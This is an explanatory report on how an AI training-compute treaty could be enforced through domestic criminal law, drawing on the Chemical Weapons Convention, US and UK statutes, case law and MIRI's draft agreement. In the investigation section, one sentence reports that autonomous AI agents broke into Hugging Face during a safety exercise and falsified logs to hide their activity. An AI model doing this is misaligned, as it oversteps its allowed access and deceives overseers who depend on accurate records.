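# Domestic criminal law, individual liability and whistleblower rewards in AI treaty enforcement

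## What does it mean to enforce an AI treaty through people and companies?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence. One proposed kind would limit development by capping the size of the computations that produce new AI models. No treaty of that kind is in force. Such a treaty would bind governments, but most of these computations take place in data centres that companies own or rent, and the companies' employees start them and decide how long they run. To keep its promise to other states, a government would have to control what these people do. It would ordinarily do this through national law, which can forbid people to exceed the cap and let courts punish those who do.

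### States and persons

Enforcement against a state puts pressure on the government that made the promise. Other governments can send inspectors to check compliance, stop selling it chips, freeze its assets abroad or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Such measures are slow to organise because several governments have to agree that a breach took place and then accept the burden of responding. Sanctions also harm people who had no part in the breach. An embargo on chips affects hospitals and universities as well as the laboratory that broke the cap, and the officials who tolerated the breach may be affected least. There are fewer options against the strongest states, since a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto any sanctions the Council might order against it.

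A country enforces an AI treaty against people and companies with tools its officials already use routinely. A prosecutor can charge a manager, a regulator can fine a company, and a licensing office can withdraw permission to run a data centre. These tools reach the people who make the decisions. A research director who is unconcerned by the prospect of trade sanctions against her country in three years' time has good reason to care about going to prison. But the government has to want to use these tools. If it would rather see the treaty broken, the main remaining option is pressure from other states. The threat of sanctions gives a government a reason to police its own companies, and if it does so competently, other governments have less reason to threaten it.

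A treaty alone seldom allows a court to punish anyone, because most treaties impose duties on states and create no offences for individuals. The International Criminal Court is an exception. It tries people directly under its founding treaty, but only for a few crimes such as genocide, and training an AI model is not among them. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect on private rights and duties until Parliament passes a statute. American courts apply some treaties directly, calling them self-executing, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being law that its courts can enforce.

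A court can impose criminal punishment only under a law that was in force when the accused acted and that defines the offence and sets the penalty. A treaty clause under which states "shall not permit" oversized computations does neither. States therefore need implementing legislation, which turns their treaty duty into rules for people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the standard model. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tells its member states that acts violating the convention must be punishable at the national level.

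### What a cap on training would count

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Computers feed it data, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this a great many times. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations in the run, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second.

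A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run needs approval or is illegal. For example, if a data centre has 20,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in about two weeks.

FLOP is useful to regulators because anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the running time can estimate the total operations, even before the model exists. But it measures the computation used to build a model, not the model's ability. As engineers find more efficient methods, they can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a cap that was once appropriate becomes too loose.

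### Criminal, civil and administrative penalties

To impose a criminal penalty, the state must prosecute the accused and prove guilt to a high standard, which in English-speaking countries is beyond reasonable doubt. For serious offences, it usually must also prove a mental element, meaning what the accused knew, intended or disregarded. Criminal penalties are the heaviest and can include prison. A civil penalty follows a lawsuit by a government agency or an injured party, who ordinarily wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not. The defendant then has to pay money or obey an order to stop, but does not go to prison. An administrative penalty requires no trial at the outset. An agency establishes the violation itself and imposes a fine or suspends a licence, and the company can then challenge the decision in court.

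All of these can be used to enforce the same cap. An administrative fine may suit a company that exceeds the cap by two percent because of a bookkeeping error, while prosecution may suit one that hides a run three times the legal size. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, relies on fines against firms. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes fines set as a percentage of a firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year, with lower maximums for small companies. Such a fine can badly hurt a large company, but the manager who gave the order faces no penalty unless the company takes action against him or another law applies to him.

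### One case, from treaty to courtroom

Suppose a fictional country, Ruritania, has negotiated a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP unless an international body approves them. The treaty can already run into problems at this stage. Ruritania's government may sign it, which signals an intention to join, but never ratify it, which is the formal step that would bind the country. A rival country with large data centres may not join. The negotiators may also have left "training run" undefined. If the term means one continuous job, a company can pause training for a day and claim that it has started a new run.

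Suppose the treaty is sound and Ruritania ratifies it. To enforce it, parliament passes a law that makes it a crime to knowingly exceed the cap and names an agency to monitor large data centres. This can fail if parliament does nothing, copies the cap into law without a penalty, or exempts whatever the defence ministry labels national security. If the law covers only computers in Ruritania, companies can also rent chips in a neighbouring country. American officials have faced this problem with export controls. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

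Hentzau AI, a Ruritanian company, wants a better model than the cap allows. It runs the 20,000 chips for 43 days and reaches about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the limit. On paper, the run is four projects, each below 10²⁵ FLOP, but each one starts from the model the previous one produced. Deterrence has failed at this point. The directors may think a lead over their competitors is worth more than any likely fine, or that nobody will add up the compute from the four projects. Some of them may believe they are within the law because the company's lawyers told them that each project counts separately.

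Anna Tarl, an engineer on the third project, notices that the model she is loading is not new. She works out the total and writes to the agency. Several things could have prevented that letter. Hentzau could have divided the work so that no engineer saw more than one project. Tarl could have kept quiet, since her visa and unvested shares depend on the company and she has signed a confidentiality agreement. She might not have known which office to write to. Even after the letter arrives, the official who reads it may be unable to tell a serious tip from a workplace grudge.

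The agency opens an investigation. It asks for the logs of every job on the chips and compares them with purchase records and electricity bills. It needs legal power to enter the data centre and staff who can understand what they find. It also needs accurate records, which AI systems, as well as the people under investigation, may be able to falsify. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The incident did not involve a training cap, but it is a reason not to rest a case on a company's own logs. Electricity bills are harder to fake because they come from another firm.

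Prosecutors charge Hentzau and the research director who approved the plan. At trial the director testifies that he thought the projects were separate, which bears on the mental element of the offence, and his experts dispute the FLOP count. The judge has to decide whether four linked jobs make one training run. If the court convicts both defendants, fines the company and sends the director to prison, the fine may still be smaller than what the model has earned. If the director had left in time for a country that refuses to extradite him, there might have been no one to imprison. The model also still exists after the convictions, and the judge can order it destroyed only if the statute allows such an order.

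When enforcement depends on an insider's report, the chance that a breach is punished is the chance of a report multiplied by the chances of prosecution and conviction. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders report half of breaches, the agency prosecutes 60 percent of those reported, and 70 percent of prosecutions end in conviction. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, so a director who would get five years if convicted faces an average of about one year when deciding whether to commit the breach. Doubling the share of breaches that insiders report would double the chance of punishment, provided the agency could handle the extra cases. Inspections or chip records might also expose a breach that no insider reports, so a well-designed system would not depend on a single report.

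### What exists at the end of 2026

The closest thing to a general AI treaty with legal force is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention contains no penalties, but Article 9 requires parties to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Cooper, Young and Choi, 2024, *CoE Convention on AI*). The official explanatory report, quoted in the same paper, mentions judicial and administrative measures and "civil, criminal and other liability regimes", and leaves the specifics to each country's legal system. One party could therefore answer a given harm with a prosecution and another with an administrative fine, and both could claim to comply.

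The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if the remaining ratifications had arrived the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

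*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mostly as a signal, and governments gain the reputational benefit of signing before they change anything at home. Signing does create one legal duty, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If the convention takes effect, a conference of its parties will monitor how they implement it, but the conference will not be a court and will not be able to impose sanctions.

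Even if more states ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, it would do little about training runs. The Council of Europe describes the convention as technology-neutral, which a FLOP cap is not. The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training an unreleased model would often fall under this exclusion.

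Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will act through its AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that EU officials negotiated knowing that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, and predicts that the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity will limit the convention's effect. The convention therefore adds few if any penalties to those that companies in the EU already face.

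The United States and China have discussed AI risk at the highest level but have not produced a treaty. In September 2026 they issued parallel statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announcing a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain or how the two countries would apply them.

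US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders want humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither side has announced a cap on AI training. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

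Even the incident channel, which is far more modest than a cap, depends on domestic rules for companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He thought the work would probably need dedicated technical staff.

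## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention make a treaty ban a crime in national law?

In banning chemical weapons, governments have already tried much of what an AI treaty would require of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 member states. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it has to cover private companies because they use many of the same ingredients to make pesticides, plastics and ink. Article VII therefore requires each member state to make the banned acts illegal for people and companies under its jurisdiction. Lawyers call this a treaty crime, an offence that a treaty obliges states to create and punish in their own law.

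### What Article VII requires

The convention is not self-executing, as the director-general told governments in the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), so a prosecutor needs a national law before charging anyone. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in full, sets out what that law must do.

Article VII, paragraph 1(a), requires a state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything that the convention prohibits to a state. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are companies, universities and other bodies that can own property and go to court in their own name. Article I lists what governments may never do, such as producing a chemical weapon or helping anyone else to obtain one, and Article VII applies that list to persons instead of setting out separate crimes for them. An AI treaty could likewise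 forbid states to conduct training runs above a compute threshold in one clause and extend the ban to everyone under their jurisdiction in another.

Paragraph 1(a) also requires "penal legislation" but does not specify the penalties. The director-general's note accepts administrative sanctions as well as criminal ones, which suits countries such as Germany, whose law does not recognise crimes by companies. The officials who prepared model legislation in 1996 wanted penalties for the gravest violations to be severe enough to deter, and observed that some countries' drafts already provided for life imprisonment.

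Paragraph 1(b) of Article VII forbids a state to permit the banned activities in any place under its control, which can include territory it occupies. The director-general read this as a duty to enforce the law and prosecute violators. A state that passes a good statute and then ignores violations is in breach, though Article VII itself contains no remedy.

Paragraph 1(c) also requires the state to extend its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. A Ruritanian chemist who makes sarin in a rented laboratory abroad would commit a crime under Ruritanian law. This duty covers only natural persons, so Ruritania need not apply its law to what a Ruritanian company does in another country. In an AI treaty this would be a serious gap. If Hentzau AI had rented its chips in a neighbouring country outside the treaty, a law that did the minimum would cover its Ruritanian engineers there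 but might not cover the company or its foreign staff.

Paragraph 2 requires states to give each other legal assistance in cases that cross borders. This might mean taking testimony, searching an office or handing over a suspect. Governments often refuse such help unless the act is a crime in both countries, a condition called double criminality. One country's law is therefore harder to enforce across borders when other countries lack a similar one. The director-general warned that a missing offence, or a penalty far outside the range other countries use, could block assistance.

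Article VII does not require a state to prosecute a suspect found on its territory or extradite the suspect to a state that will. In 1998 the Harvard–Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, was drafting a separate convention that would have made these acts international crimes that any country could try. States have not adopted it.

The remaining duties are administrative. Each state must name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other member states. It must tell the OPCW which laws and other measures it has adopted, and it must protect information the OPCW gives it in confidence. Reporting takes a government little work and lets the OPCW keep a public record of which states have acted. Confidentiality matters to chemical companies because inspectors may see their production methods, and AI companies would have the same concern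 about their training methods.

### What a model statute contains

The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains draft clauses for these duties. Its legal notice describes them as illustrations rather than model provisions, and the kit leaves the penalties blank for each country to fill in. But a country with few specialist lawyers could assemble most of a statute from it.

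The convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Specially designed munitions and equipment also count as weapons. A pesticide factory can legally hold a tonne of a poisonous ingredient, but a jar of the same substance may be a weapon if its owner plans to kill someone with it. Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

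For monitoring, the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and companies use large amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. Under the kit's clauses, a company may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and ordinarily only in a licensed facility. Makers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals must declare what they produce. All these companies must keep records and promptly report any loss or theft. The kit also suggests that traders alert the National Authority when they doubt a customer's purpose, for example because an order exceeds what any lawful use would need.

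OPCW inspectors may visit a declared plant, accompanied by officials of the host state. The plant's staff must open their records, allow sampling and accept continuous monitoring instruments. The state presumes consent unless the company objects by a deadline. If it objects, the National Authority applies for a search warrant on the inspectors' behalf, and the judge must grant it if the convention's conditions for an inspection are met. The company can appeal, but the appeal does not delay the visit. Refusal can count as criminal obstruction only once a warrant exists, which respects the protection that many constitutions give against searches.

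Besides making or using a weapon, the kit's list of offences covers building a production facility, exporting scheduled chemicals illegally, failing to submit a declaration, and leaking confidential information. Each offence has a blank for the mental element, with "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence" as suggestions. A legislature could therefore require intent for making a weapon but only gross negligence for a company's failure to declare its production. An AI statute could distinguish similarly between running an illegal job and keeping poor records of one.

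Anyone who attempts an offence, conspires to commit one or helps someone else commit one faces the same liability as a person who completes it. This lets the police act before a weapon exists. Early action would matter at least as much for a training run, which may take weeks to cross a threshold. If the law punished only completed violations, an agency that discovered Hentzau's plan on the tenth day could not prosecute until the company broke the cap.

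The state can also confiscate chemical weapons and can seize a production facility, close it, and have it destroyed or converted. An AI statute would need an equivalent power over trained models.

### Three national laws

The United States made chemical weapons a federal crime in 1998, in section 229 of title 18 of the US Code. The section forbids anyone from knowingly developing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or attempting or conspiring to do so. It applies to acts in the United States and to acts by US nationals abroad, as Article VII requires. Congress went further and included attacks abroad on US nationals and US government property, according to the text of the act on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

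A court can impose a fine, a prison sentence of any length, or both. If someone dies as a result of the violation, the penalty is death or life imprisonment, according to the official text on GovInfo. The Attorney General can also bring a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. The maximum civil penalty is $100,000 per violation, according to Lexaris' *18 USC 229A*, an unofficial copy of the section. That would do little to deter a large AI company, so a statute that copied this structure would need a higher maximum.

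Britain implements the convention through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which carries a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Section 2 makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, or to engage in military preparations to use one, according to JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors, a criminal defence firm. The Act applies to British nationals abroad and also to companies incorporated in Britain, which closes the gap in Article VII. It also puts part of the burden of proof on the accused. Someone found with a chemical weapon has a defence if he can prove that he neither knew nor suspected, and had no reason to suspect, that it was one.

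According to the 1998 OPCW note, Sweden went further and let its courts try a crime against the convention wherever it took place and whatever the accused's nationality. This is universal jurisdiction, which most countries reserve for a small number of crimes. If several countries with large technology industries applied it to illicit training runs, a research director who fled abroad would have fewer safe places to go, although a government would still have to arrest her.

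### *Bond v. United States*

The most important test of the American statute was the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 Bond learned that her husband was the father of her best friend's unborn child, and she decided to poison the friend. According to Marquette University Law School's *US Supreme Court Review*, she used two toxic compounds, 10-chloro-10H-phenoxarsine and potassium dichromate. Barnes (2014), in *Supreme Court throws out ‘two-bit’ conviction based on chemical weapons ban*, reports that Bond tried 24 times, putting the chemicals on the friend's doorknob, car and mailbox. The friend could usually see the chemicals and avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with water.

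Federal postal inspectors investigated because Bond had tampered with a mailbox, and their cameras recorded her. Federal prosecutors charged her with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The charge fitted the words of section 229, since the compounds were toxic and poisoning a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

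Bond's appeal concerned the limits of federal power. American states handle most ordinary crime, including assault, and Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it. The Justice Department argued that the power to make treaties was enough to support the law. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) supported this argument. In that case, The New York Times reported, the Supreme Court held that if a treaty is valid, there can be no dispute about the statute that carries it out. Bond's lawyers replied that the president and the Senate could then give Congress power over almost anything by making a treaty about it.

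On 2 June 2014 all nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that section 229 did not cover what she had done. He reasoned that Congress must say clearly when it wants federal law to take over ordinary local crime, and that a broad definition of "chemical weapon" was not clear enough. Read literally, the law would apply to many products in a kitchen cupboard. Roberts gave the example of a parent who considers killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. The other three justices thought the statute did cover Bond but was unconstitutional as applied to her, as SCOTUSblog explained. The majority did not rule on the constitutional question, so it left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, though a later court could still narrow it.

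The difficulty in *Bond* arose because Congress copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon into a criminal statute. Negotiators had made the definition broad so that no government could hide a weapons programme behind a gap in the wording. In the statute, it also covered the use of poison in a domestic quarrel, so the judges narrowed it. The narrower law is harder to predict, because prosecutors and defendants must now guess which uses of a poison a court will find too local for the statute to cover.

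An AI law that banned the training of "dangerous models" could run into the same problem. It might cover a student who adapts a small model to write fraudulent emails. A court reluctant to punish the student under an arms-control statute might interpret the law narrowly, and a large company could later exploit that reading. A compute threshold avoids most of this problem, because ordinary local crimes don't involve training runs of 10²⁵ operations. Congress could also state plainly that the law applies to runs inside a single state. It could rely on its power over interstate commerce as well as on the treaty, since AI companies buy chips and sell services across state lines, which would give the statute some protection if the Supreme Court later narrowed the treaty power.

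### Convictions

Few people have faced trial under these statutes. Marquette University Law School's commentary *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that prosecutors seldom use the American statute, and Roberts wrote that the government had identified only a handful of cases. The defendants included a man with enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people and another who tried to obtain nerve agent for an attack on a federal courthouse.

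Britain's first sentence for producing a chemical weapon came in 2010, fourteen years after the 1996 Act. Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham, had made ricin, a poison, in a quantity that could have killed nine people. The jar stood in his kitchen for about two years, according to The Independent's *White supremacist jailed over chemical weapon*. He admitted that offence and several terrorism offences, and a judge sentenced him to ten years. The gap was apparently longer for the 1974 Act on biological weapons. When a judge sentenced a woman in 2014 for obtaining the poison abrin, the lawyers on both sides knew of no earlier sentence under that Act, according to the sentencing remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2014).

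In 2015, a jury convicted Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, of attempting to possess a chemical weapon. He had agreed to buy 500 milligrams of ricin on the dark web for £320 from an undercover FBI agent, as IBTimes UK's *Breaking Bad fan Mohammed Ali jailed for 8 years* reported. The judge sentenced him to eight years, saying that "a deterrent sentence has to be passed", according to The Independent. Because of the sting, Ali never had a chemical weapon, so he might have gone free if the law had not made the attempt a crime.

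Ali had told the jury that he was only curious. That motive is hard to classify under a definition that depends on purpose, because curiosity is not a plan to hurt anyone but is not obviously research either. *When is a Chemical Weapon Not a Chemical Weapon?* (Sellers, 2017) uses the case to show how hard the ban is to interpret when prosecutors apply it to individuals rather than to states and large organisations.

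Prosecutors often have an easier charge available. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Harry Whittaker sentencing remarks* (2026) concern a man who had 7.5 kilograms of potassium cyanide with labels that included "Weapon of mass destruction" and "Zyklon B". For the cyanide, he pleaded guilty to possessing a regulated substance under the Poisons Act 1972. According to JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors, prosecutors need to show that a member of the public had the substance without a licence. They do not have to prove what the person wanted it for.

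In another case, Jordan Richardson had written out an attack plan and instructions for making mustard gas. He was convicted on six terrorism charges, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Islamic convert convicted of planning terror attack*. American prosecutors can also choose between laws. In 2004 Congress removed the exception for chemical weapons from the general statute on weapons of mass destruction, according to the amendment notes on OpenJurist, so that statute now overlaps with the chemical weapons statute. A count of convictions under the chemical weapons statutes therefore understates how often courts punish people for acts connected with chemical weapons.

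All of these defendants were individuals, and most had small quantities. Prosecutors used a different law in the better-known case of an industrial supplier, Frans van Anraat. He was a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq a precursor of mustard gas in the 1980s, and in 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The convention did not exist when he made the sales, so prosecutors could not have used a law implementing it. The small number of convictions may mean that the convention has deterred companies, that few companies ever wanted to make chemical weapons, or that violations go undetected. We cannot tell which from the cases alone, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

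### How long states took to pass the laws

Many governments joined the convention long before they had a law to enforce it. In November 1998, more than 18 months after the convention took effect, only 40 of 119 member states had told the OPCW what measures they had taken. The OPCW found 26 of the laws it reviewed comprehensive enough to work, and only 18 applied to acts by nationals abroad.

Progress over the next five years was modest. The OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003) counted 51 states, a third of the membership, whose laws covered all the areas the OPCW considered key to enforcement. In October 2003 the member states adopted a plan of action to have the missing laws in place by November 2005. Many states missed that deadline, and the annual conference again called on them to act without delay. Seven years later, only 47 percent of member states had laws covering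 all key areas, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012).

| Date | Member states | States in the fullest category | What the category measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 119 | 26 (22%) | Laws that looked comprehensive enough to implement the convention |
| September 2003 | 153 | 51 (33%) | All key areas of enforcement |
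| July 2012 | 188 | 88 (47%) | All key areas, including declarations by chemical plants |
| 2013 | 189 | 107 (57%) | All "initial measures" |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 (67%) | All "initial measures" |

Part of the rise after 2012 comes from a change in the measure. In 2013 the member states agreed on "initial measures", which the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes as the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare. They consist of definitions, controls on listed chemicals and their transfer, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. The "key areas" used in 2012 had also included declaration rules for chemical plants. The number of states in the fullest category rose by 19 in about a year, and the easier test probably explains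 some of that increase. The comparison from 2013 to 2025 is sounder and shows 23 more states in that category.

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported some implementing legislation. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the initial measures and 36 had laws covering only some. The other 27 had adopted no law or had not told the OPCW about one, though 25 of them had a draft. The figures rely on governments' own reports. Some states reported less complete laws in 2025 than before, which the OPCW blames partly on poor record-keeping. When a state does not reply to the annual request for information, the OPCW generally reuses its previous entry. Only nine of the 27 states without reported laws replied in 2025.

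The delay seems to have more to do with limited resources and competing priorities than with opposition to the ban. The Cook Islands told the OPCW in 2002 that it had a draft law, but that more urgent business and a shortage of resources had kept the draft from parliament. Other governments have since mentioned staff turnover and a lack of technical expertise. Countries joining an AI treaty would face the same difficulties, but the delays might do less harm. A country without large data centres cannot quickly host a very large training run, so negotiators could first insist on laws in the countries that have the chips. The rest would still need a basic ban before a company moved its chips there.

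The OPCW already separates the duties roughly this way. Every member needs the initial measures, and members with declarable chemical plants must add licensing, declaration and inspection rules. By July 2025, every member except Somalia had taken at least the easiest step, setting up a National Authority.

### Chemicals compared with computation

A cap on training runs resembles the convention's schedules more than its definition of a weapon. The schedules list the substances a company must declare, and a compute threshold would determine which runs need approval. In both cases an official can check the facts without knowing what anyone intends. The convention also limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and the kit allows governments to exempt a laboratory from licensing if it makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine. A rule that adds up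 quantities in this way would have helped the prosecutors in Ruritania, where Hentzau divided one large run into four smaller ones.

The purpose-based definition is harder to transfer to an AI treaty. Chemical weapons have a recognisable purpose, to harm people with poison, and most companies that handle toxic chemicals can show that theirs is different. An AI company that exceeds a training cap will also have a peaceful purpose, such as discovering drugs or writing software. If the cap exists because a very capable model might be dangerous whatever its makers intended, that purpose should not excuse the company. An exception for peaceful purposes would exempt nearly every company that the treaty was meant to restrain.

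Under a purely numerical rule, a prosecutor need not prove why a company trained a model, but a company that stays just below the limit is safe even if it wants to build something harmful. The convention avoids this by combining numerical limits with a test of intent, so a toxic chemical that appears on no schedule is still a weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it. An AI statute could likewise combine a fixed cap with an offence of deliberately arranging a training run to evade it, though proving that offence is a separate problem.

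The convention's record on updating its lists is discouraging. In November 2019 member states agreed to add chemicals, including Novichok-type nerve agents, to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change applied in the national law of only 82 of the 193 members. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had not made the change or had not provided the information. The purpose-based definition limits the damage, because any law that uses it already banned Novichok agents intended as weapons.

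A FLOP cap would have no such safety net. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. After five years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that once required 3.2 × 10²⁶, or 32 times as much. A country that took five years to lower its cap would have permitted models that the treaty was meant to stop. An optional clause in the kit lets the government update the list of chemicals by regulation, without a new act of parliament. A national AI law could let the government update the threshold in the same way, or it could refer directly to whatever number the treaty body has set. But some constitutions may not allow a foreign body to change what counts as a crime, and companies would need notice before a new limit applied to them.

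Chips are in some ways easier to control than chemicals. Davison made ricin in a kitchen, but 20,000 AI chips and their power supply need a much larger building. Governments could license the data centres and require declarations from a fairly small number of companies. A trained model is harder to control than a jar of ricin, because an employee can copy it to another country before the police arrive to seize it. Confiscation works best if it comes early, which is another reason to punish attempts and to let inspectors examine a training run while it is under way.

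A chemical company has little to gain from making sarin and can obey the ban without losing much business, whereas an AI company might regard a larger model as its most valuable future product. The same penalty would therefore have to outweigh a much stronger incentive. The convention offers a tested way to write a treaty ban into national law, but the few convictions under the resulting laws, mostly of extremists and lone offenders, are weak evidence that such a law would restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake.

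## What would the proposed AI treaties and bills make a crime?

Since 2024, research groups and legislators have drafted several treaties and bills that would punish people for developing AI. Most of the recent ones target artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is much better than humans at every intellectual task. Prosecutors might act too late if the law punished only completing such a system, so the drafters have had to choose an earlier act to forbid. A treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers large training runs, unmonitored collections of chips and some kinds of research. The American and British bills base their prohibitions mainly on what a model can do.

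### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It comes from MIRI, a research organisation in California that has warned for years that ASI could cause human extinction. Article I of the draft gives states a general duty to prevent the creation of ASI, and later articles turn that duty into limits that an inspector can check.

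Article IV requires states to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The Strict Threshold is a tenth of the cap in the Ruritanian example, and developers had already passed it by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but a company that trained a new one above the threshold would break the rule. The limit is low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. The members could change it later.

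Article V would bar anyone from gathering more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies use widely, and the draft converts other chips into H100-equivalents based on their performance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect someone with a gaming computer but could affect a university department.

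The chip limit protects the training cap. The chips in the Ruritanian example are about as fast as an H100 in practice, so 16 of them would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². An unmonitored group of chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but could not break the main ban in any useful time. A company that linked ten such groups would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so a national law should count chips that work together as one cluster. The limit would also give prosecutors a simpler charge, because they could prosecute a company for keeping 200 chips in an undeclared building without having to work out what the chips had computed.

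Article VIII of the draft bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would weaken the FLOP cap. It also bans research that would help people defeat the verification system. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. This is the hardest of the bans to turn into a crime, because a new training method may exist only in a notebook or a conversation, whereas a data centre uses electricity and leaves purchase records. In the United States, researchers would also use the First Amendment to challenge any limit on publication.

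Article IX requires states to enact penalties that deter, but lets each state choose them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If one member chose prison and another a fine, extradition between them could fail, because extradition treaties commonly require that the offence carry at least a year in prison in both countries. Hentzau's research director could then avoid prison by moving to a member state that punishes the offence only with a fine.

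### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban ASI on 3 September 2026. The text was not yet public, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that support for the bill was unclear. They unveiled it on 23 September. It did not yet have a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

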